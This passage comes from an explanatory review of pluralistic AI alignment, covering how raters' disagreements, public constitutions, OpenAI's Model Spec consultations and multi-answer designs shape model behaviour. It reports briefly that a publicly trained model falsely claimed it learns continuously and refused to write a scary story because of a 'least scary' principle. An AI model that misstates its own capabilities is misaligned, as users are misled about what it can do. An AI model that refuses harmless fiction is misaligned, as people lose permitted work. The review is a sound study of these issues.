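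Kirk and colleagues point out that the groups in the real experiment were small and that participants chose their own topics, so a group might have preferred a different model because its members asked about different things. The British sample gave similar results. The researchers also found groups of people who had sent prompts with the same meaning, including seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Their ratings still differed, so topics can't fully explain individual differences.

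No model won a majority, and even the most popular one in the American sample was participants' first choice at most 45% of the time when it appeared. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. However, picking at random among the four models on offer would give only 25%, and people who preferred another model may have liked the popular one nearly as much, so the figure doesn't show that it served them badly.

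### Preferences that raters had no way to express

All these comparisons depend on which answers the raters see. If nobody had sampled answer V, which surveys all the views, no voting method could have chosen it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study mostly by researchers at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) suggest that such gaps are common even for everyday requests.

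One example is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If the model offers a religious rater four secular replies, the rater has to pick one, and the data records only which secular reply they preferred. Recruiting more religious raters wouldn't help if they had to choose from the same replies.

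The team surveyed 15,000 adults, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from an emphasis on security, or "survival", to self-expression. Participants read ordinary prompts, such as a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user had once dated. For each prompt, they chose among answers from either end of a scale, a balanced answer and a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

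People's choices varied widely in every country, with most near the balanced middle and many towards each end. The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. In English, almost all the models favoured secular and self-expression values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that these answers match only 41% of human preferences.

To get the 41%, the researchers took the lowest score that any model reached on each scale, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They left out every time someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Leaving it out was fair, because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other options and so gave that side two chances. But these rates also show that the standard kind of answer was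 often popular. The study therefore shows that models cover a narrow part of what people want, but not that 59% of people dislike what they get.

The sets of answers that raters choose from are just as narrow. Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers contained one that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned towards survival values. If the four answers are independent, about one answer in 25 leaned traditional. Making a model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably help, and it changed the wording more than the values.

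### Asking for four different answers

As a remedy, the team proposes making the answers in a set differ on purpose. It calls this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The team told a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models evidently could write such answers but seldom did so by default.

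To test whether this improved training, the team used GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always preferred one end of a scale on prompts from PRISM, then trained models on those choices. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimisation. Each figure is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer as expressing the desired value better than the original model's answer, so 50% means no improvement.

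| Value the simulated rater preferred | Answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Four deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model given an extra sentence of instruction produced more useful data than 21 models without it. This held in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, model size and training method that the team tried. The exception was an attempt to steer the small model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

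The same judge labelled the training data and marked the results. Zhang, Milli and colleagues defend this because they wanted to know whether a preference could be learned at all, and any error in the judge's idea of "traditional" would be the same in training and testing. That is reasonable for their question, but they didn't ask religious users whether they recognised their values in the trained model's replies. They also trained a separate model for each value, so the experiment shows how to learn conflicting preferences but not how one model should combine them.

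The method needs an extra safeguard for factual questions. Asking for condolence messages that reflect diverse values produces different kinds of comfort, but asking for answers about vaccine safety that do so could produce a false statement. If raters who distrust official sources choose that statement, training will reward it. A developer who accepts accuracy as a minimum standard would have to check the answers before raters see them.

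### Disagreement inside a group

Averages by gender or country would be a good guide if people in each group mostly agreed. Ali and colleagues measured this for toxicity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between people who rated the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the answers. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, so within each group, people who rated the same answer disagreed about 62% as much as they would have if the ratings were shuffled. The other groups ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants.

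The paper also reports that raters differed on 85% of items, but that includes cases where one chose "agree" and another "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random among five options would differ 96% of the time. Alpha is the better measure, though it can't distinguish firm differences of opinion from raters' wavering.

Because people within each group disagree so much, dividing them by gender would help very little. Suppose 52% of women and 47% of men call an answer toxic, about the gap the regression implies. With equal numbers of women and men, a single majority vote would rate the answer acceptable and overrule 49.5% of people. Separate votes for women and men would overrule 47.5%. Training two models would double the developer's work to satisfy one more person in 50, and the 48% of women who saw nothing toxic would get a model presented as representing women but trained on a verdict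 they disagreed with.

Nationality was no better at predicting which answers people chose for the everyday prompts in the five-country survey. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that Inglehart and Welzel's scales did not explain differences between countries in these choices, even though people within each country chose very differently from one another. The same scales explain much of the difference between countries on questions such as the importance of God or whether abortion is justifiable. A model built for Brazil would therefore need to serve much the same range of preferences as one built for France.

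Language affected the models more than nationality affected the people. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. Language is a poor basis for adapting a model to its users, because a Hindi speaker with secular values might get answers closer to those values by writing in English.

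Demographic groups can still reveal that a model fails a particular community, as the White panels' choices did, and a developer can't notice such a failure without recording who gave which rating. But they are much less useful for predicting what an individual wants. Grouping people by their actual choices, as Chakraborty and colleagues' method does, would make more sense for that, but it requires many ratings from each person. Participants in the gender study rated only five answers each, and the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons.

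Community Alignment, a dataset from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, comes closer. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, with a median of 67 per person. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The team told raters to rely solely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, the opposite of OpenAI's approach in 2022. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about a single prompt. Many comparisons include the rater's reasons.

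It is less representative than the survey, since every rater needed some English and recruitment fell short of its demographic targets. A bigger gap for disputes about truthfulness and guardrails is that the team excluded politics, health, hate speech and misinformation when it generated the shared prompts. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then usually only one person judged the answers.

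## Asking the public for shared principles

People who rate answers differently might still agree on the rules a model should follow, so a developer could ask the public for written rules and train one model to apply them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried a version of this with about 1,000 people. Both found considerable agreement on rules, though much of it weakens when a rule is used to choose between two answers.

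### A constitution by vote

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but the survey company could not match them on race. The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter produced many unusable replies.

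Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and could add their own statements after about 30 votes, but they couldn't talk to one another. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used. Some were deliberately contentious, including one requiring the AI to protect free speech and avoid censorship, even of potentially harmful content.

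Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements, and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as reporting crimes.

Polis also looks for groups of people who vote alike. It turns each person's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, and an algorithm divides the map into clusters. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.) The team then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees:

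$$\text{GAC}(s) = P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group B})$$

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, so it would win an ordinary vote, but its score is only 0.38. The team took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. That put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3% of each group.

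The scoring formula gave the smaller group a veto, so it is unfair to call the result a kind of majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) does. But only groups that the algorithm finds get a veto. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, whatever the other 14% think. That 14% might include people who distrust official sources and are scattered across both groups.

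### What the vote kept and what it dropped

The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to choose one response over another. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles beside the company's 58. About half the concepts overlap. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and they more often describe good behaviour than forbid bad behaviour.

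Most votes were lopsided. The median statement scored 0.25 on an index where 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. If nobody passes, this is a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could therefore "transcend partisan divides".

The discarded statements make this less encouraging. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won support from both groups. Yet under the final constitution, the model should encourage the common good and also respect human autonomy. Participants accepted both values but disagreed about which should come first, and the selection method left that disagreement out of the constitution.

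Something similar happened with guardrails. The statement against censorship has no counterpart among the 75 principles. One principle favours responses that go along with the user's questions "without filter", while another rules out responses that advise on unlawful acts. The constitution doesn't specify which applies when a user asks about breaking the law.

Under the principles on truth, responses should be "as truthful as possible", stick to facts rather than opinion, reflect "all sides of a situation" and acknowledge more than one correct answer. People who trust expert consensus and people who want to hear every view will each find a principle they like. A response about the minimum wage can follow all of these principles reasonably well, but on vaccine safety they can lead to different answers.

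Selecting for agreement also favours statements with little content. The constitution favours responses with "the most good qualities" or that are "most acceptable" or "more convenient", which few people would probably vote against. One of the more useful principles favours the response least likely to give information without high confidence in it. A developer could use it to choose between a model that guesses and one that admits ignorance, whereas a bare request for accuracy leaves that choice open. This principle came from one of the researchers' starting statements and passed in both groups.

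### From the principles to a model

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In Constitutional AI, a language model chooses between the responses in each pair by applying one principle drawn at random from the constitution, and its choices are then used to train a reward model.

The principles therefore act much like raters. Suppose the language model picks answer S under the principle about facts and answer V under the principle about all sides. The reward model pools these choices into one score, as it would for two people. Repeating an idea would give it extra weight, which is partly why the team merged similar statements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles "up to the model" and gave every principle equal weight, although some probably matter more to people than others.

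The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Human raters saw little difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. The paper labels this measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was less harmful.

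The models' replies are more informative than these scores, although two of the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model declined to give a view, while the public model answered no and explained the evidence. The public model's reply on climate change reads like an attempt to obey several principles in one paragraph. It said that it doesn't judge whether climate change is real, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus that it is real and caused by humans, and finally left the truth to "human scientists and citizens".

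Other replies followed a principle in a way participants may not have intended. One principle in the public constitution is to choose the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to write a very scary story about death. People who voted for that principle may have been thinking of threatening machines rather than fiction. Some PRISM participants had complained about this kind of limit.

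When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The standard model replied that new information and experiences don't change what it knows. Huang and colleagues present the public model's reply as matching a principle about learning from mistakes. It does, but it is also misleading, so it breaks the principles about truthfulness.

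Such examples can't show how reliably the model follows its constitution, and the team had no direct measure of this. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

### OpenAI compares the public with its rules

OpenAI started with example answers and used them to test the existing rules in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to read English.

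Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts whose best answer may be a matter of opinion. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal response, which gave participants more of a choice than four versions of the same reply would. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two rankings.

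People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So participants disagreed with the company's view more often when an answer had to call somebody's belief unfounded.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. The rules leave room for interpretation, and OpenAI had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like.

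Researchers and a reasoning model at OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, one change made clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any topic, politician or party, provided it doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them.

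Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences. OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibit campaign messages written for individuals or segments of the public, even if a person checks each message before sending it. A large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company postponed until it had worked out safeguards.

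Overruling participants on tailored messages was defensible, because they had judged single answers and never saw what a million such messages might do to an election. But it also shows that, in Coyne's terms, participants supplied evidence about public opinion and had no authority over the result. OpenAI says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

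### The criteria behind the rankings

OpenAI later published the participants' reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 prompts. Participants rated suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own.

One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. On average, participants gave positive ratings to presenting arguments for and against, but also to taking "a clear, one‑sided stance" instead of a balanced summary. In another prompt, a manager who thought women too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favoured both stating a clear moral objection and using a neutral tone that doesn't scold. Some of these averages may be unreliable, because when a participant added a criterion, nobody else rated it.

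The team also made a shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. For basic income, it keeps the pros and cons and drops the one-sided stance. For the hiring prompt, it keeps a warning about legal risk and a challenge to the stereotype but drops the moral objection and the neutral tone, so the criteria still don't specify how disapproving a model should sound.

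Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers with 982 people. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the crowd's combined order on about three-quarters of pairs. The short version, with the conflicts removed, did about as well on average as the full one, but an average doesn't show how it served people whose criteria the team had removed. The team warns that the short version often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

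### What the companies' rules say now

Both companies have revised their rules since these exercises. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in September 2025, partly in response to the public input, and again on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The August update clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. It also adds a section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits, which Anthropic's public model had misled its user about.

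OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) warns against vague agreement. It calls "Be honest" a good value but "not a complete decision procedure", and says that rules should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". For example, the Model Spec asks for both honesty and warmth, and settles one conflict between them by ruling out white lies that flatter users against their interest. A participant who put kindness first could read that rule and object to it, which they couldn't do with a reward model.

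Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The model should not adopt "a different factual stance" because of hints about what the user believes. This is weaker than the minimum standard of accuracy that Kazeev and Phan propose, which no preference can override.

TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes an early 2025 version of the Model Spec as calling for fair representation of "significant viewpoints from reliable sources" on contested questions. This is more specific than the public constitution's "all sides" because it limits the viewpoints to those from reliable sources, though someone still has to judge which sources are reliable.

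Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should not tell white lies and should, by default, offer balanced information on political questions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives the public a vote on its rules. OpenAI invites comments and runs consultations, but its staff approve the final text.

### Writing statements that a group can accept

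Polis selects among statements that participants wrote, which might not include one that suits both sides. A language model can instead draft new statements for a particular group. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, built at DeepMind using a model with 70 billion parameters.

The study involved 3,211 people in Britain, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The language model drafted 16 statements from each group's opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system chose the draft with the highest average. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one took the person's own opinion as an input, so the same statement could score high for one member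 and low for another. The system combined the members' scores in a separate step, so the researchers could change the rule for combining them.

Participants preferred the chosen statement to the best-liked opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. About half of the questions divided the group at first. On 41% of those, everyone at least mildly agreed with at least one of the system's statements.

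In one of the paper's examples, the system's statement kept part of a dissenter's argument but rejected the conclusion. Three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted them lowered, another wanted lower limits only in built-up areas, and the third thought the current limits were mainly fine. The statement called the current limits appropriate, then recommended stricter enforcement and teaching people about fuel use and pollution, which were among the first person's reasons for lower limits.

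To check whether the system used the group's actual opinions, the researchers secretly left out the opinions of one or two members when generating some statements. Those members rated their agreement with the statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality about the same. So a well-written statement can seem fair to people whose opinions it leaves out. In these small groups, choosing the draft that best suited the least satisfied member made no measurable difference compared with choosing the one that suited members best on average.

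Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and so misrepresent the minority. They also didn't train the system for factual accuracy, so a group that shares a misconception could endorse a statement that repeats it.

Google DeepMind's later system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts several statements and predicts how each member of a group would rank them. Members, including dissenters, then criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system revises it. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

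Both systems write statements for people who have just given their opinions on one question, but a chatbot's rules have to cover millions of people and questions nobody has asked yet. A statement can also include a disagreement ("some of us think..."), while an instruction to a model can do so only by telling the model to present both views.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Public consultation can make people seem to agree more than they do. People approve "be truthful" because the words leave out what they disagree about, and the model or the developer settles the disagreement when applying the rule. Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle but not on how to carry it out.

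A defender can reply that many institutions work this way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements *incompletely theorised*. Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a modest rule that explains why, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. Leaving the theory out lets them decide the case and spares the losing side an attack on its fundamental beliefs. Similarly, people who trust health agencies and people who trust clinical trials can agree on what a chatbot should say about vaccines without sharing a theory of knowledge.

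But Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on an abstract principle by people who differ over particular cases, which he calls incompletely *specified* agreement. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but many of them disagree about abortion. The public constitution contains many such agreements. Sunstein's defence of judges who agree on outcomes doesn't show that people who endorse the word "truthful" have agreed on an outcome. It fits OpenAI's exercise better, because participants there ranked actual answers and could agree on the best one for different reasons.

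Agreement on abstract principles is still useful. A country can adopt a constitution that promises free speech before its citizens agree on what counts as speech, and they can then argue about cases within a common framework. OpenAI similarly compares the Model Spec to a constitution supplemented by case law, and says that published rules help people coordinate "even when they disagree". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers.

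A court hears both sides, gives reasons and can usually be overruled. But when a language model ranks the principle about facts above the one about all sides during training, nobody argues the other side or publishes a ruling. The examples in the Model Spec partly make up for this by recording how the company wants hard cases to come out, but the company still both writes the rules and judges how they apply.

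The philosopher John Rawls offers a more demanding version of the reply. In an *overlapping consensus*, people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Unlike parties to a truce, they would keep to these principles even if they became strong enough to impose their own views. Similarly, a religious user and a secular user might, for different reasons, both want a chatbot to state facts accurately and leave questions of faith to them.

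Rawls also expected citizens debating fundamental political questions to rely on common sense and on the findings of science where these are not controversial. That supports a minimum standard of accuracy on the number of electors. It helps less with vaccines, because someone who thinks the science is controversial won't accept that it meets this condition.

A consultation could test how much of the agreement on a principle remains when the principle is applied. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, letting them deliberate, and asking them to judge particular cases. A developer could also show people the answers that a rule they supported produces. For example, those who voted for "least scary" could read the refusal to write a ghost story. If they still supported the rule, their agreement would cover that case. If they split, the developer would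 have found a disagreement that the vote did not reveal.

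## One model that gives more than one answer

Malaysia has two defensible dates of independence. The Federation of Malaya gained independence from Britain in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate how a single score can lose information. If most raters pick 1957, training rewards that date and treats 1963 as a worse answer instead of a second correct one.

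A model could also give both dates and say which state each belongs to, and hardly anyone would object. So when people disagree, a developer doesn't always have to pick a side. A single model can give several answers in one reply, or different replies to different people.

### Favourite answers and acceptable ones

Chua and colleagues analysed judgments from 20 Malaysians. The other 24 of the 44 selected participants didn't finish or failed quality checks. The team took topics from local forums, social media and podcasts. Language models turned these into prompts about subjects such as religion, dialects and pay, and wrote three answers to each. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts in the final set. They marked every answer acceptable or not, with a reason, and could accept all three or none.

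Most preference data records only which answer a person likes best. This format comes closer to recording every answer the person would accept, and two people's demands conflict only if no answer is acceptable to both.

On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. One prompt was about using Bahasa Melayu, the national language, in a private company. All three participants accepted practical advice about office life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business habits. A method that keeps only one winner would discard the second answer. On 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for first, so the choice of winner was arbitrary.

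The same data also support nearly the opposite reading. People accepted the winning answer to each prompt in 286 of 321 judgements, or 89% of the time. They may have different favourites and still be content with the same reply. In the example with answers S, V and U, if everyone would accept their top two, S would satisfy 55% of people and V would satisfy everyone.

Neither percentage is strong evidence. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had marked answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two majority-approved answers, and the winners would have been acceptable 86% of the time. The 79% therefore doesn't show that the answers appealed to distinct cultural outlooks. The evidence for that is in the participants' written reasons, and the paper gives only a handful of examples. The sample was also tiny, and Chua and colleagues don't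 present it as an estimate for Malaysia. The study does offer a better question to put to raters. Developers need to ask which answers people would accept in order to tell whether one answer is enough.

### Three designs

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three designs for a model that gives more than one answer, and later research has largely adopted them. In *Overton pluralism*, named after the political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable, the model presents the range of reasonable views in one reply. In *steerable pluralism*, it adapts on request to a stated perspective. In *distributional pluralism*, it gives each answer as often as the people in a given population would.

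The designs behave very differently when people dispute a fact or disagree about a refusal.

| Design | "Are COVID-19 vaccines safe?" | A request for frank information about drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the range | One reply gives the verdict, the objections and what investigators found | It can't both answer and refuse, but it can answer and explain why some people would rather it didn't |
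| Adapting on request | The reply cites trials for a user who wants trials, or argues that vaccines are unsafe for a user who wants that | It answers users who ask for frankness and refuses those who have switched a limit on |
| Matching a population | It calls vaccines unsafe as often as the public does | It refuses as often as people would want it to |

The range of answers a model presents depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Under the last criterion, a popular falsehood could count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest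 that a model state how well supported each view is. They also allow further top-down restrictions, such as safety rules, and a developer could add a minimum standard of accuracy.

Matching a population's mix of views suits a model that stands in for survey respondents, but it is a strange way to answer individuals. If 30% of people want a refusal and the model refuses 30% of the time, a user who asks three times has a 97% chance of getting at least one answer. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a developer needs tight control. Randomness also serves preferences poorly. In the S, V, U example, a model that gave S 55% of the time and V 45% of the time would give people their first choice only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), while always giving S would do so 55% of the time.

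### How much of the range do models cover?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, ran the largest human test of the first design. Their 1,208 American participants roughly matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person wrote their view on three of 60 contested questions, then read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each answer represented that view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and the team used the votes to group them by viewpoint, much as Polis does. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group that held it rated the answer at least 4 on average.

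On gun control, for example, participants fell into six groups. An answer that represented only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would cover two of the six viewpoints and score 0.33. The team also calculated a weighted score that counts each viewpoint by how many people hold it. This answer's weighted score would be about 0.66.

The eight models, all from 2025 or slightly earlier, each covered 35% to 41% of viewpoints. The best answers of all eight combined would have covered 69%. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score, while a model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52.

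Models can get low scores like these without leaving views out, because a group's average also falls when an answer describes its view in words its members don't recognise, or gives it one line among six. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) adds that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval of the whole answer, and that longer answers are harder to read. So an answer that tries to represent everyone may only partly satisfy each group.

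Covering many views is also different from seeming neutral. A bland centrist reply can look neutral because it leaves out the opinions people actually hold. Among seven models that an earlier study had tested for perceived political slant, those that covered more views tended to look more slanted, though with so few models this could easily be chance.

Developers can train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives, not repeating themselves and using a tidy format. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 27 on an automated measure of coverage when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 47 after training, without that request. But language models had written the reference perspectives and people had only reviewed them, so the test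 doesn't show that anyone felt represented.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore want two measurements. *Coverage* is the share of the views people hold that appear in the answer. *Validity* is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. A model could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can invent, but that would lower its validity. Neither measures whether a view is true. Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose questions that facts alone can't settle, so we can learn little from their scores about a dispute like the one over vaccines.

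Ordinary post-training may already move models partway towards this design. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* describes how pretrained models give many short, varied answers, while post-trained models combine much of the same information into one longer answer.

### Can a model still take the other side?

A model can adapt on request only if it can still express views that training didn't favour. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with questions about everyday decisions, each with an option for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end and tested them repeatedly during training.

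As intended, the versions that learned by imitating the favoured answers soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions. But as training continued, all the models became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. This decline extended to subjects that training hadn't covered, and it grew when the team weakened the drift penalty. It appeared later when models answered in their own words, and some that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

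Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction, or were able to but didn't. They showed each model two answers and asked which one expressed the requested view. On most questions where steering had failed, the model could no longer identify the correct answer. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the model's default.

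The experiment deliberately trained models on one side of a dispute, whereas commercial post-training mixes many goals. Even so, it suggests a further problem with hard training on a pooled score, which can almost eliminate an answer that many raters preferred: users who want that answer may not be able to get it back by asking. The recognition result is more encouraging because it suggests that a developer can keep a firm default and repair the model's ability to depart from it.

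A model also has to work out which of a user's preferences matter for a given question. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six reward models and AI judges the profiles of imaginary users and asked which of two answers each user would prefer. A full profile contained four style preferences and about 200 value statements based on real survey responses. With the full profile, the best judge was right less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That second figure is partly a result of selection, because the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given only the relevant statements. The lower accuracy with the full profile is still informative, since that profile also contained the relevant statements.

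When the judges had to choose between an answer with the right values and one in the right style, they tended to choose the one in the right style. Without a profile, they favoured long, confident and secular answers. A user who wants cautious answers from a religious viewpoint may therefore have to overcome several defaults at once.

Commercial models differ in how far they can be steered. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) groups Phi-4 and Claude 4 as weakly steerable, and Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 as strongly steerable. The strongly steerable models moved a long way both toward and away from values such as benevolence. Whether that is desirable depends on which requests a model should accept. A developer could reasonably want a model that will argue for any tax policy but won't become less kind when told to.

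### Matching a chosen mix

There is less evidence for the third design. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the percentages of Americans who gave each answer to Pew survey questions. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to about 0.13. Making the untrained model choose more randomly lowered the distance to 0.17. Training on one topic helped with another only when the two were related. Jo also trained a version on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and it became worse at creative tasks. That side effect is a reason for caution, although we can't tell from one very small model how a large one would behave.

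A model can also match the population overall while making large errors about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second say yes. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall rate of 50% exactly.

A developer can choose the mix instead of copying it from a survey. Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target share for each perspective and then training for high scores while keeping close to the target. If the match is exact, the result is

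$$\pi(y \mid x) = \tau(s)\,\pi^{*}(y \mid x, s)$$

Here $s$ is the perspective that answer $y$ expresses, $\tau(s)$ is the target share for that perspective, and $\pi^{*}(y \mid x, s)$ is the distribution ordinary RLHF would give over answers with that perspective. The reward model still determines which statement of the expert view or which survey of all sides is best, but the target shares now determine how often users see each kind. In the S, V, U example, a target of half S and half V would make the model give V half the time, even under the hard training that would otherwise produce V 93% of the time.

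Someone has to set the target, of course. A target could also give a falsehood zero share, which copying the public's answers would not.

### Learning preferences from a few choices

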